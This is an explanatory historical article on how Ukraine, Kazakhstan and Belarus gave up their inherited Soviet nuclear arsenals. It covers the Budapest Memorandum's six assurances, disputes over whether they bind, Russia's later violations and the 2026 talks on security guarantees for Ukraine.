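# The Budapest Memorandum and post-Soviet nuclear disarmament: is it safe to give up a powerful capability?

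## What did Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus inherit, and how did they give it up?

The Budapest Memorandum is a short political agreement that the leaders of Ukraine, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom signed in Budapest on 5 December 1994. Ukraine was joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and had agreed to remove all nuclear weapons from its territory. In return, the other three gave it security assurances, which were promises to respect its borders and not to attack or coerce it, with no duty to defend it. Belarus and Kazakhstan received similar memoranda at the same summit. The weapons were Soviet ones that were in these three former Soviet republics when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. The last warheads had gone to Russia by the end of 1996. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, and the disarmament of the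 1990s has since become a standard case in arguments over whether a state can safely give up a powerful capability.

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state and commits not to acquire nuclear weapons. The drafters made no provision for a nuclear-weapon state breaking into several countries. In Just Security's *Ukraine’s Ironclad Security Is Inseparable from Peace*, Thomas Graham recalls advising the State Department in April 1992, as a lawyer at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that the treaty's negotiators had meant five to be the limit, so only one successor could take the Soviet Union's place.

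### The arsenals in 1991

The Soviet Union left behind about 29,000 nuclear weapons, more than two thirds of them in Russia. Diplomats worried most about the strategic weapons outside Russia, which were the long-range missiles and heavy bombers that could reach the United States.

| | Ukraine | Kazakhstan | Belarus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 176 (130 SS-19, 46 SS-24) | 104 (SS-18) | 81 (SS-25, mobile) |
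| Warheads on those missiles | 1,240 | 1,040 | 81 |
| Heavy bombers | 44 | 40 | none |
| Nuclear cruise missiles for the bombers | about 600 | 370 | none |
| Strategic warheads in all | about 1,900 | about 1,400 | 81 |

The counts come from Budjeryn's *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (2022) and from *The Trilateral Process* (2011) by Pifer, a US diplomat who helped negotiate Ukraine's disarmament. Hoffman's *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* gives the same figures from a 1998 status report by the Carnegie Endowment and the Monterey Institute. The number of cruise missiles is the least certain. Budjeryn found estimates for Ukraine ranging from 588 to more than 1,000, while a former negotiator whom Pifer cites put the number at 672 and the total number of strategic warheads at 1,944. By any of these counts, Ukraine had the third largest arsenal in the world.

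Ukraine also had about 2,500 short-range tactical weapons, by the usual estimate, and Belarus had more than 100. These were the first to leave. The Soviet army had begun pulling tactical weapons back to Russia in the late 1980s, and in the autumn of 1991 the American and Soviet presidents each announced large withdrawals. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, halted the shipments in March 1992 because he had no proof that Russia was dismantling the weapons it received. They resumed within about a month, once Russia had agreed to let Ukrainians observe the dismantling. In Washington on 6 May, Kravchuk told reporters that about half the weapons had gone. The next day he said that all had gone except those of the disputed Black Sea Fleet. Either his defence ministry had not told him about the remaining shipments or the Russians had not told the ministry. Ukraine had received nothing for the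 uranium in these warheads, and its negotiators later raised this.

### Who could launch, guard and service them

Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had nuclear weapons on their territory but lacked operational control, the practical ability to arm, target and launch them. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet president, passed the launch codes to Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, on 25 December 1991. Five days later the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association of former republics, agreed that the Russian president would decide on any use of nuclear weapons in agreement with the heads of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which gave each of the three a veto on paper. But the command lines, some of them long underground cables, ran straight from the missile units to Moscow and bypassed the republics' governments, whose leaders did not fully know what was on their land, as Budjeryn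 explains in Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022). According to PBS Frontline's *Soviet Successor States With Nuclear Weapons on Territory*, none of the three could use the weapons independently of central command in Russia.

Belarus and Kazakhstan did not try to change this arrangement, but in April 1992 Ukraine's defence ministry began to assert what it called administrative control. Officers and soldiers of the rocket forces could swear loyalty to Ukraine, leave the service or move to Russia. According to Budjeryn and Bunn (2020) in *Budapest Memorandum at 25*, many rocket units, including some with custody of warheads, took the oath in mid-1993, and there were reports that Ukraine was also trying to gain access to the control systems. By then Ukrainian crews ran and maintained the missiles from day to day. Russia and Ukraine both said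 that a launch needed orders from Russian rocket headquarters and from the Ukrainian president, and Kravchuk once showed a visitor an envelope that he said contained the codes.

American officials learned only in the autumn of 1993 that Ukrainians guarded all the bunkers where spare warheads and the bombers' cruise missiles were stored. They had assumed the guards were Russian. Pifer reports that Russian commanders were not much troubled, since they had served beside these men for years, though they had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads as a precaution. Servicing still depended on the Russian manufacturers. Ukrainian archive documents introduced in *Security for Disarmament* (Budjeryn, 2018) show that leaders in Kyiv worried about the safety of ageing warheads and about the leverage this dependence gave Moscow. So Ukraine had custody of the weapons and at least a claimed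 veto over their use, but it could not fire them. Whether it could have acquired that ability is disputed.

### From a declaration to a treaty

Ukraine announced its non-nuclear intentions before it was independent. On 16 July 1990 its parliament, the Rada, adopted a declaration of sovereignty that renounced accepting, producing or acquiring nuclear weapons. Budjeryn gives two reasons in the Arms Control Today interview. The 1986 Chernobyl explosion had turned anti-nuclear feeling into anti-Moscow feeling. The drafters also believed that Ukraine could never leave the Soviet Union while Soviet nuclear units on its soil answered to Moscow. Belarus adopted a similar declaration within two weeks, but Kazakhstan did not.

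Some senior officials in Washington at first saw merit in leaving nuclear weapons outside Russian control, as a hedge against a resurgent Russia. James Baker, the secretary of state, disagreed. He thought only one Soviet successor state should have nuclear weapons, and this became US policy. Russia's government wanted the same thing.

START I, the July 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their strategic arsenals, now covered missiles in four countries. It could not work without Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which could refuse to let inspectors in. But making them parties to the treaty as Soviet successors might suggest that they had also inherited the Soviet Union's nuclear status. The Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992 addressed both problems. Article I made Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine parties to START I as Soviet successors, and Article V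 bound all except Russia to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states "in the shortest possible time". The leaders of those three countries each added a letter promising to eliminate all nuclear weapons on their territory within seven years.

Graham was sent to Lisbon to settle the last details. He needed one meeting each with the Belarusians, the Kazakhs and the Russians, but after three with the Ukrainians he still did not know whether they would sign. They signed after Baker telephoned their foreign minister and spoke to him in a way that a colleague of Graham's said he had never heard one man speak to another.

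The protocol did not settle who owned the weapons in the meantime. Russia's parliament soon added its own condition that START I would not take effect until all three countries had joined the NPT. This gave Ukraine considerable bargaining power, because two nuclear powers were now waiting for its parliament to vote.

### Two easier cases

Belarus hardly bargained. An American negotiator told Budjeryn that persuading it was like "kicking open an open door". Fallout from Chernobyl had contaminated about a fifth of its territory, and its head of state, Stanislau Shushkevich, was a nuclear physicist who had entered politics through Chernobyl activism. In July 1992 the government placed the missile divisions under Russian jurisdiction and agreed a schedule for removing them. On 4 February 1993 its parliament was the first of the three to vote to join the NPT, without asking for money or guarantees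 beforehand. "We have nothing to do with these weapons," Shushkevich told the deputies. The few who objected were mostly old communists who wanted Russian missiles to stay as protection and as a remnant of the Soviet Union.

Kazakhstan took longer to decide. It too had a nuclear grievance, because the Soviet army had carried out about 456 tests at Semipalatinsk, in the north-east, before a popular movement got the site closed in August 1991. But President Nursultan Nazarbayev had wanted to preserve the union and disliked the idea of Russia alone inheriting its arsenal. In November 1991 he suggested joint control of the weapons, with two keys. The following month he privately assured Baker that Kazakhstan would join the NPT, but declined to sign the pledge that Ukraine and Belarus gave in writing. Graham recalls that Nazarbayev said publicly that Kazakhstan would join as a nuclear-weapon state,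 and told American visitors in January 1992 that he had turned down Middle Eastern offers to buy warheads.

By May 1992 he had changed his mind. Kazakhstan ratified START I that summer, before any other former Soviet republic, and joined the NPT in February 1994. The missiles themselves were a small loss for Russia, since START I already required it to scrap half of all SS-18 launchers and the silos in Kazakhstan could count towards that half.

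### Massandra and the Rada's conditions

The main dispute in Ukraine was over who owned the weapons. The government held that Ukraine was as much an heir of the Soviet Union as Russia was, had helped to pay for the arsenal and was entitled to something for giving it up. In July 1993 the Rada voted 226 to 15 for a foreign-policy doctrine that claimed the weapons as Ukraine's own but ruled out using them. Many in Moscow and Washington saw this as a step towards keeping them. Russian diplomats also raised the legal objection that Ukraine could join the NPT only as a non-nuclear state, and could not do so if it owned nuclear weapons. In Budjeryn's reading of the Ukrainian debate, advocates of a real deterrent were few and marginal, and the ownership claim was mostly about fair payment and equal standing with Russia. Ukraine's later conduct fits that reading better than the fear that it meant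 to keep the weapons, although some officials did talk in 1992 and 1993 of keeping the newer SS-24 missiles.

Kravchuk and Yeltsin tried to settle the matter between themselves at Massandra, in Crimea, in September 1993. Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia within two years of ratifying START I and receive reactor fuel in exchange. It would also sell Russia its share of the Black Sea Fleet, and Russia would cancel $2.5 billion of its energy debt in return. The deal fell apart almost at once. Critics in Kyiv said that Kravchuk had given away too much, and the Russians accused one of his advisers of striking the word "all" from the text on warheads. The two sides still dispute whether he did so before or after the text was final.

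On 18 November the Rada ratified START I and the Lisbon Protocol, but with conditions that undid much of both. It rejected the protocol's commitment to join the NPT promptly. It held that Ukraine had to eliminate only 36 per cent of its launchers and 42 per cent of its warheads, and made the rest depend on security guarantees, money for dismantling, and compensation, including for the tactical weapons Ukraine had already given up. American officials were dismayed. But the resolution listed what Ukraine wanted in return for disarming, and within two months Ukraine had an answer to most of these demands.

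### The exchange of 1994

After Massandra, the United States joined the talks between Russia and Ukraine. Negotiators from the three governments met in Washington in early January 1994, and Kravchuk, Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January. Ukraine promised to send every warhead to Russia for dismantling and to join the NPT, and it was to receive four things in return.

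The first was reactor fuel. Warheads contain highly enriched uranium, which engineers can dilute into the low-enriched uranium that power stations use. Russia would return the diluted equivalent of the uranium in the strategic warheads as fuel rods for Ukrainian reactors. It would deliver the fuel while Ukraine was shipping the warheads, so that neither side had to go first. In the first ten months, Russia would send 100 tons of low-enriched uranium and Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads. Russia's atomic ministry had no cash to begin, so the United States advanced it $60 million under an existing deal to buy Russian uranium.

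The United States helped pay for dismantling through the Nunn-Lugar programme, which Congress had created in 1991. Ukraine's share was to be at least $175 million. The programme helped to take apart the missile complexes and bombers, transport the warheads and house officers who no longer had jobs. The United States at first refused to release any of the money before the Rada ratified, but in June 1993 it agreed to pay once Ukraine began taking warheads off missiles.

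Debt relief does not appear in the published text. Ukraine insisted on payment for the uranium in the tactical weapons. Russia was willing to cancel part of a gas debt that it had little hope of collecting, but it feared that other former republics would ask for the same if it said so publicly. Yeltsin therefore promised the debt relief in a private letter, and the two governments settled on $400–520 million in February. Kravchuk also wrote a private letter, which contained a deadline of 1 June 1996 that he did not want the Rada to see.

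The security assurances came last. The United States, Russia and Britain would give them once Ukraine had joined the NPT. Ukraine had asked for a binding guarantee but did not get one.

Ukraine bargained far harder than Belarus and Kazakhstan, but they received similar assurances, and the Trilateral Statement promised them compensation for their uranium too. Ukraine's clearest additional gain was debt relief, which Russia kept quiet so that nobody else would claim it. By compensating Ukraine, the other signatories also conceded that the warheads had been Ukraine's to give up, which Budjeryn thinks mattered as much to Ukraine's leaders as the material gains.

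### The last warheads

The Rada ratified START I again in February 1994, this time without the conditions. It did not vote to join the NPT until 16 November, under a new president, Leonid Kuchma, and its resolution still described Ukraine as an owner of nuclear weapons. Russia refused to accept the resolution. American officials proposed that Kuchma hand it over with a diplomatic note stating that Ukraine was joining as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and the negotiators agreed on the wording only hours before the ceremony in Budapest on 5 December. START I took effect the same day.

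Trains had been carrying warheads to Russia since March 1994. By the middle of March 1995, according to a US Defense Department report summarised by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the three countries had taken 1,555 warheads off missiles and sent 1,097 to Russia, faster than START I required. Kazakhstan finished first. Its last SS-18 warheads left on 24 April 1995, according to a Russian army newspaper report from that week, relayed in the Jamestown Foundation's *Last Warhead Leaves Kazakhstan* (1995). Ukraine's last two trains left on 31 May 1996, a day before Kravchuk's secret deadline, and Ukraine destroyed its last missile silo in October 2001.

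The last warheads left Belarus on 23 November 1996, according to wire reports that the Nuclear Weapon Archive (1996) recorded three days later. Alyaksandr Lukashenka, elected president in 1994 on a promise of closer ties with Russia, had suspended the withdrawal in July 1995 with eighteen missiles still in place, arguing that two countries about to unite had no reason to move them. The transfers resumed only after a visit from the Russian defence minister and a further delay. Hoffman also gives November 1996 but wrongly has Belarus finishing before the others.

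## What did the Budapest Memorandum promise, and did the promises hold?

Ukraine sent its last warheads to Russia eighteen months after the Budapest signing, in return for security assurances. The official text, the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994, UN Treaty Series, vol. 3007, no. I-52241), contains a preamble and six promises. Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom make the first five to Ukraine, and all four countries make the sixth to one another.

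### The six points

In point 1, the three powers commit to respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders, in line with the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 political declaration on European security. Ukraine had asked for the words "existing borders". When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia had recognised Ukraine's borders only within the Commonwealth of Independent States, and in 1993 its parliament claimed the Crimean port of Sevastopol. According to *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28* (Soldatenko, 2023), Russia wanted to repeat the Commonwealth condition in the memorandum, but Ukraine refused. In Budapest, Russia therefore accepted Ukraine's borders, including Crimea, without conditions for the first time. Point 1 includes no provision for what happens if one of the three powers stops honouring the commitment.

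In Point 2, the three powers reaffirm their obligation not to threaten or use force against Ukraine's territory or independence, and promise never to use any of their weapons against it except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter. The promise covers conventional as well as nuclear weapons. But it does not require the three powers to stop anyone else from attacking Ukraine, and it names nobody to judge whether a claim of self-defence is genuine.

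Point 3 rules out economic coercion meant to make Ukraine's sovereign decisions serve another country's interest. This was a real concern because Ukraine depended on Russian gas. The memorandum contains no test for telling coercion from a price dispute or an ordinary sanction.

Under point 4, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States must seek immediate action by the UN Security Council to help Ukraine if it becomes the victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used". This promise is usually read as not covering a conventional invasion. Even when it applies, the three only have to ask the Council to act, and Russia, as a permanent member, can veto that action. The memorandum makes no provision for aggression by one of the three.

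In point 5, the United States, Russia and Britain promise not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless Ukraine, together with a nuclear-weapon state, attacks one of them or their allies. They had already promised this to every non-nuclear member of the NPT.

Under point 6, the memorandum's only procedure, all four countries will consult if a situation "raises a question concerning these commitments". The clause was new, and Ukraine valued it because it could bring the Americans and the British into a quarrel with Russia. But it imposes no deadline, no penalty for staying away and no duty to decide anything. Ukraine had wanted more. *Filling the Security Void of the Budapest Memorandum* (Soldatenko, 2025) includes an excerpt from a Ukrainian draft treaty under which the parties would have consulted in order to help Ukraine remove the threat and to impose sanctions on the state responsible.

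Ukraine did avoid some concessions. It did not promise to stay neutral between Russia and NATO, the Western military alliance, and the text does not limit the help other countries may give it. Pifer and his Ukrainian counterpart, Borys Tarasyuk, both recall American negotiators also promising orally that the United States would take a strong interest in any Russian violation and would respond, though nobody seems to have discussed how.

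The consultation clause may have worked once. In 2003 Russia began building a causeway towards Tuzla, a Ukrainian island in the strait between Crimea and Russia. Oleksandr Chalyi, a former Ukrainian diplomat, says Ukraine invoked the clause and informal talks with Russian and American diplomats helped to end the crisis. According to other accounts, Ukraine decided not to invoke the memorandum. Both could be true if Ukraine used the clause without making a formal request.

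### "Assurances" in English, "guarantees" in Russian and Ukrainian

American diplomats used "guarantee" to mean a commitment to come to a country's defence, like the one NATO allies had. They offered Ukraine only "assurances", and wrote that word into the English text. The Russian and Ukrainian texts, which are equally authentic, use the words for "guarantees".

The Americans had anticipated this problem when negotiators finished the Trilateral Statement in January 1994. According to Pifer's history of the talks, the US delegation stated for the negotiating record that "guarantee" in the Russian and Ukrainian versions was to carry the sense of the English "assurance". This is good evidence of what the Americans meant, and it shows that Ukraine's negotiators had notice of it. But it concerned the Trilateral Statement, and the memorandum that followed eleven months later contains no such definition.

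Some attribute the difference to translation, because Russian and Ukrainian treat "guarantees" and "assurances" as synonyms. Soldatenko disagrees. Both languages have a closer word for "assurances" (*zavereniya* in Russian, *zapevnennya* in Ukrainian), and he thinks the parties probably chose different terms on purpose, because the Rada was unlikely to accept the weaker one. The UN's French translation is weak evidence against him. Its title also uses *garanties*, although French has the word *assurances* and the translators didn't need a parliament's approval. "Guarantees" may simply have been the customary term in these languages.

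### Is it legally binding?

Russia has argued since 2014 that the memorandum is a political declaration, not a treaty. Some Western lawyers agree. Robert Lawless, a law professor at West Point, regards it as a set of one-sided commitments and notes that the three powers mostly "reaffirm" what they had promised elsewhere. Pifer says State Department lawyers went over the English wording to keep the commitments political. In the English and Russian versions, the memorandum "will become applicable" on signature, which is softer than the usual treaty formula. The United States had taken the same position as Russia in 2013, when Belarus complained that American sanctions violated its own memorandum. The US government replied that the sanctions targeted human rights abuses and that the document was "not legally binding".

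The case that the memorandum is a treaty starts with its Ukrainian version, in which it "enters into force upon signature". The International Court of Justice treated those words as a sign of a binding agreement in a dispute between Somalia and Kenya. Five months before Budapest, in *Qatar v. Bahrain*, the court had held that the minutes of a meeting bound two states because they listed commitments. Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, had also made its vote to join the NPT conditional on security guarantees in an "international legal document", after striking out the word "memorandum". Ukraine registered the text with the UN as a treaty on 2 October 2014. As the UN secretariat stresses, registration does not make a document a treaty, but the United States and Britain did not publicly object.

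Soldatenko argues that the parties left the memorandum's legal status unclear on purpose, because the Rada would not ratify without a legal commitment and the three powers would not sign anything clearly binding. A text that supported both readings satisfied both sides. This would explain why four governments with capable lawyers left out a sentence that could have settled the question. NATO and Russia included such a sentence in their 1997 Founding Act, which describes its commitments as political. But if Pifer is right that the Americans told the Ukrainians plainly that the memorandum's commitments were political, the ambiguity was less a shared design than something Ukraine's government needed to get the deal through parliament. Ukraine has not been consistent about their status either. In 2010 its parliament described the memorandum as containing "political obligations" when it asked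 for something stronger.

Whether the memorandum is a treaty matters less than the length of the dispute suggests. The ban on force in point 2 repeats Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which binds Russia either way. If the whole text were a treaty, the other parties would have a legal duty to consult and the pledge on borders would have firmer legal ground, but nobody would be obliged to defend Ukraine.

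### Crimea, Munich and the full-scale invasion

In late February 2014, after mass protests drove Ukraine's president from power, Russian troops without insignia began seizing airports and other sites across Crimea. Russia annexed the peninsula in March, after a referendum held under occupation in which voters could not choose to keep things as they were. The seizure and annexation broke points 1 and 2. The United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan called Russia's actions a breach of the memorandum.

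On 1 March the Rada appealed to the memorandum's signatories. Four days later the American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian colleague in Paris for consultations under point 6. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in the city but did not attend. On 15 March Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have declared the referendum invalid. Russia then backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine and sent its own troops there. In November 2018 its coast guard fired on three Ukrainian naval vessels near Crimea and captured them. Ukraine asked the signatories for urgent consultations, but again the four parties did not meet.

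At the Munich Security Conference on 19 February 2022, with Russian troops massed on Ukraine's borders, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had tried three times since 2014 to convene the memorandum's signatories, without success, and was now trying a fourth time. If this attempt also failed, he said, Ukraine would have every right to doubt the whole package of decisions made in 1994. Russia launched its full-scale invasion five days later, and on 25 February it vetoed a UN Security Council resolution condemning the attack.

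### Russia's defences

Russia has offered several justifications, which are not very consistent with one another. Lavrov claimed in 2016 that the memorandum's only obligation was not to attack Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Pifer remarked that anyone could disprove this with less than half a minute of research. The obligation Lavrov described is point 5, and the memorandum contains others.

Vladimir Putin gave a different reason in March 2014. He said that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state, with which Russia had signed no binding documents. But countries make agreements with states, not particular governments, so a change of government, even a violent one, does not release the other side. Russia was also inconsistent. Once it admitted that its troops had been involved in Crimea, it maintained that they had acted within its existing agreements with Ukraine, which could hardly have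 survived if Ukraine had become a new state.

Russian officials also said that Russia had never promised to force people to remain part of Ukraine against their will. That is true, but Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's borders and keep its army out, and its troops controlled Crimea before anyone there voted on joining Russia. The officials also accused the United States of breaking the memorandum first by organising a coup in Kyiv. Even if it had, no clause allows one signatory to seize Ukrainian territory because another broke the memorandum.

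The defence Russia offered in 2022 had the strongest basis in the text, because point 2 makes an exception for self-defence. Putin claimed self-defence on the morning of the invasion, citing Article 51 of the UN Charter and the two breakaway "republics" in eastern Ukraine that Russia had recognised three days before. But Ukraine had not attacked Russia, and the "republics" lay within the borders Russia had accepted in 1994. The UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to deplore the invasion as aggression in violation of the Charter.

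### Did the United States and Britain break their word too?

Only Russia attacked Ukraine, though people often say that all three powers betrayed it. The United States and Britain have respected Ukraine's borders. They supported Security Council action in 2014 and 2022, although on the usual reading point 4 did not require them to. They also imposed sanctions on Russia and sent Ukraine money and weapons. The memorandum did not require them to fight, and they ruled out sending their own forces to do so.

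The complaint is stronger on consultation. The two countries met Ukraine in Paris in 2014, but Zelensky says they left later requests unanswered. Point 6 commits them to consult whether or not Russia attends. The oral promise to respond is harder to judge because nobody defined it. Pifer thinks it should have meant military assistance. For several years the United States sent only non-lethal equipment, and the first American anti-tank missiles did not arrive until 2018.

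Soldatenko makes the broader claim that because Ukraine gave up its weapons in exchange for the memorandum, the United States and Britain must help it now, whatever the text requires. Their 2014 statement with Ukraine gives this claim some support, since it described the signatories' obligations as given "in return for Ukraine giving up its nuclear weapons". Bill Clinton, who signed for the United States, has said he regrets his part in persuading Ukraine to disarm. NV's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026) reports that he wrote on this year's anniversary that Ukrainians "have every right to expect the rest of us to keep ours". This is a strong moral argument for helping Ukraine, but it does not show that the United States and Britain broke a promise to defend it, because they had refused to make one.

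### The same promises to Belarus and Kazakhstan

Belarus, which had given up its nuclear weapons most readily, has since accepted Russian ones. Lukashenka let Russian troops invade Ukraine from Belarusian territory in February 2022. Three days into the war, he held a referendum that removed the aim of being neutral and nuclear-free from the constitution. In March 2023 Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and Lukashenka reported the first deliveries that June.

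Belarus's foreign ministry cited the memorandum to defend this decision. It argued that Western sanctions were the economic coercion that point 3 forbids, so Belarus was entitled to look after its own security. It also argued that the arrangement complied with the NPT because Russia would keep control of the warheads. Point 3 is vague enough that the complaint about sanctions is arguable, but it doesn't give a country the right to respond to coercion by hosting nuclear weapons. Belarus is now in roughly the same position as in 1991, with nuclear weapons on its soil and no operational control over them.

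Kazakhstan has stayed non-nuclear and nobody has attacked it, but it has reasons to worry. It shares a long border with Russia and has a large ethnic Russian population in the north, and in 2014 Putin said that the Kazakhs had never had a state before Nazarbayev created one. Kazakhstan's leaders have been careful, keeping the country in Russia's military alliance and customs union while building ties with China, Europe and the United States. In January 2022 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called in Russian-led troops during violent unrest, and they left within weeks. That June, on stage beside Putin, he said that Kazakhstan would not recognise the "republics" in eastern Ukraine.

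Russia made the same promises to Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan but invaded only Ukraine, so the wording of the promises cannot explain the difference. Russia's aims towards each country, and how far each tried to leave its influence, probably can. Belarus stayed an ally, Kazakhstan kept on good terms with Russia, and Ukraine turned towards the European Union and NATO. This account is plausible, but three cases are too few to confirm it. Even so, Kazakhstan's safety is poor evidence that the assurances work, since Russia may never have wanted to break them there.

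### What Ukraine now wants in writing

Ukrainian officials have since sought firmer guarantees than the memorandum gave. "No more Budapest Memorandums", wrote Andriy Yermak, then Zelensky's chief of staff. In 2022 Ukraine proposed a Kyiv Security Compact of legally binding guarantees, in contrast to the memorandum. On the thirtieth anniversary, in December 2024, the foreign ministry called the lack of real guarantees in the 1990s a strategic mistake that Russia had exploited and that Ukraine's partners must correct. In February 2025 a draft minerals agreement between Ukraine and the United States, quoted by Soldatenko, offered American support for Ukraine's "efforts to obtain security guarantees".

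The talks since then have focused on Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. After Putin met President Donald Trump in Alaska in August 2025, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff said the United States could offer Ukraine "Article 5-like protection". According to Meduza's *Zelensky questions whether Kyiv and Washington mean the same thing* (2026), Jared Kushner, another of Trump's negotiators, said in Berlin on 19 November 2026 that Russia had become comfortable with a guarantee based on Article 5. Zelensky replied that he was not sure the Americans understood the article as he did. To him it meant partner forces on Ukrainian soil. Putin, who met Trump and Xi Jinping in China the same day, again called foreign troops in Ukraine unacceptable.

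Article 5 does not require allies to station troops in each other's countries. It obliges each ally to take such action "as it deems necessary", which could be less than war. Zelensky is asking for allied soldiers in Ukraine, whose presence would make it harder for their governments to stay out if the country were attacked. *Мир без гарантий или гарантии без мира* (Дунина, 2026), published in the Ukrainian magazine Focus the day after Berlin, cites political analysts with the same worry. They warn that a guarantee on the American reading could be another Budapest Memorandum, because the United States would first consult on whether to step in. Such a consultation would be close to what point 6 of the memorandum provides.

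*Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine* (Zoria, 2026) reported on 23 November that any guarantee would go to Congress. A vote there could prevent another dispute over whether the promise is binding, which the negotiators of 1994 never settled, but it would not determine how much the United States must do. At that point Ukraine had still not seen a written commitment. It was also under time pressure. UNN's *The Trump administration wants Ukraine and Russia to reach a peace agreement* (2026) relayed media reports that the United States wanted a deal by January 2027.

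There was some progress at the end of November, when General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands NATO and American forces in Europe, came to Kyiv with what Zelensky called "concrete options for security guarantees". Chronicle.lu's *Ukraine's Zelensky Discusses Security Guarantees With Top Nato Commander* (2026) reports that Davyd Arakhamia, one of Zelensky's negotiators, told Reuters that the American position on Article 5 was now "much clearer". Neither of them described the options in public. On 4 December officials from Ukraine, five European countries, the EU and NATO reviewed the guarantees again with the American envoys. They called on Russia to agree on a date for talks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *E5/NATO/EU/Ukraine Statement on Today's Ukraine Peace and Security Consultation* (2026).

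Russia fired ballistic missiles at Kyiv the next day, the memorandum's thirty-second anniversary. In a statement carried in Ірта-fax's *Чому Будапештський меморандум став гірким уроком в історії України* (2026), the Ukrainian foreign ministry described what Ukraine had relied on in 1994 as "political commitments" and said that arguments over the memorandum's legal nature could not excuse inaction.

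## Was giving up the weapons a mistake?

Ukraine's official complaint is that it received too little in 1994 for giving up the weapons. Many Ukrainians now go further and think their country should have kept them. Whether they are right depends on whether Ukraine could have turned what it inherited into a usable arsenal, what it would have lost by trying, and whether the arsenal would have kept Russia from invading.

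### The debate of 1993

The best-known case for keeping the weapons predates the memorandum. In the summer of 1993, the American journal Foreign Affairs published two opposing essays. In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer (1993) argued that only nuclear weapons could reliably protect Ukraine, because it could not hold off Russia with conventional forces and no Western country would give it a meaningful guarantee. He expected disputes over Crimea, the Black Sea Fleet and the 11.5 million Russians living in Ukraine. He also thought Ukraine would keep its weapons whatever anyone said. In *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, Steven Miller (1993) opposed a nuclear Ukraine, though he took seriously the argument that the weapons would stabilize the region and protect a frightened state.

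Ukrainians had recent reasons to be afraid. *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (Blair, 1993) describes how the leaders of the August 1991 coup in Moscow sent the commander of Soviet ground forces to Kyiv to threaten an armed takeover. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017), a study of Ukrainian and American archives, reports that when an NGO gave members of parliament Ukrainian translations of both Foreign Affairs essays, the members asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's and none of Miller's.

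Mearsheimer was right about the most important things, since Russia did attack, beginning with Crimea, and nobody had promised to fight for Ukraine. But he was wrong that Ukraine would keep its weapons, which it agreed to give up about half a year later. He also expected the Ukrainian army to resist doggedly and then lose. Nearly five years into the full-scale war it has not lost, partly because of Western help that he did not foresee. Pifer's *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, from Stanford's research centre CISAC, puts American help alone at well over $100 billion by the end of 2024. Miller's case cannot be checked against events in the same way, because it concerned a nuclear Ukraine that never came about.

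Mearsheimer advised Washington to quietly help Ukraine become a nuclear power. He warned that American opposition would isolate Ukraine and might encourage Russia to strike, since the United States had tolerated Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor. Ukraine's leaders had to decide without the American support his plan assumed.

### Could Ukraine have kept a usable arsenal?

Ukraine could probably have overcome Moscow's control of the launch codes, which defenders of disarmament often cite. Pifer, who has defended the deal for years, conceded to George Bogden (2022), in the magazine Persuasion, that Ukraine had the expertise to do so if it had chosen to. Sinovets and Budjeryn collected estimates that it would have taken six to eighteen months. A factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built the SS-24 missiles, and firms in Kharkiv had made guidance systems for other missiles and the devices that block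 an unauthorised launch. The bombers' cruise missiles would have been easier to take control of. Ukrainians already guarded them, and Blair thought their coded locks would only cause a delay.

Hitting Russia with these missiles would have been difficult, because the Soviet Union had built them to reach the United States. According to Blair, the SS-24 could not hit anything closer than 2,700 kilometres, which ruled out targets in European Russia. The older SS-19 had flown about 1,000 kilometres in tests, roughly the distance from its base at Khmelnytskyi to Moscow. But the SS-19 ran on highly toxic fuel, was not made in Ukraine, and reached the end of its service life in 1998.

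The warheads would not have lasted either. Ukraine's foreign ministry expected them to expire within five to ten years. They contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that technicians have to replace regularly because half of it decays in about twelve years. Ukraine had uranium mines, fifteen power reactors and possibly a Soviet warhead design, but it had no plants for enriching uranium, extracting plutonium or making warheads. *Denuclearization Again?* (Budjeryn and Sinovets, 2018) cites a 1993 study in which Ukrainian scientists thought they could enrich uranium within five to seven years. If so, new warheads might have been ready about the time the old ones expired.

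In 2017, a former head of Ukraine's space agency told Budjeryn that the agency had estimated an enrichment plant, a warhead plant and new controls for the SS-24s would together cost $3 billion. That was somewhat more than the energy debt Russia had offered to cancel at Massandra. The foreign ministry expected to spend a further $400–500 million a year on reprocessing material from old warheads. Ukraine would also have needed satellites for targeting and early warning. The $3 billion figure relies on one man's memory, and weapons programmes usually exceed their first cost estimates.

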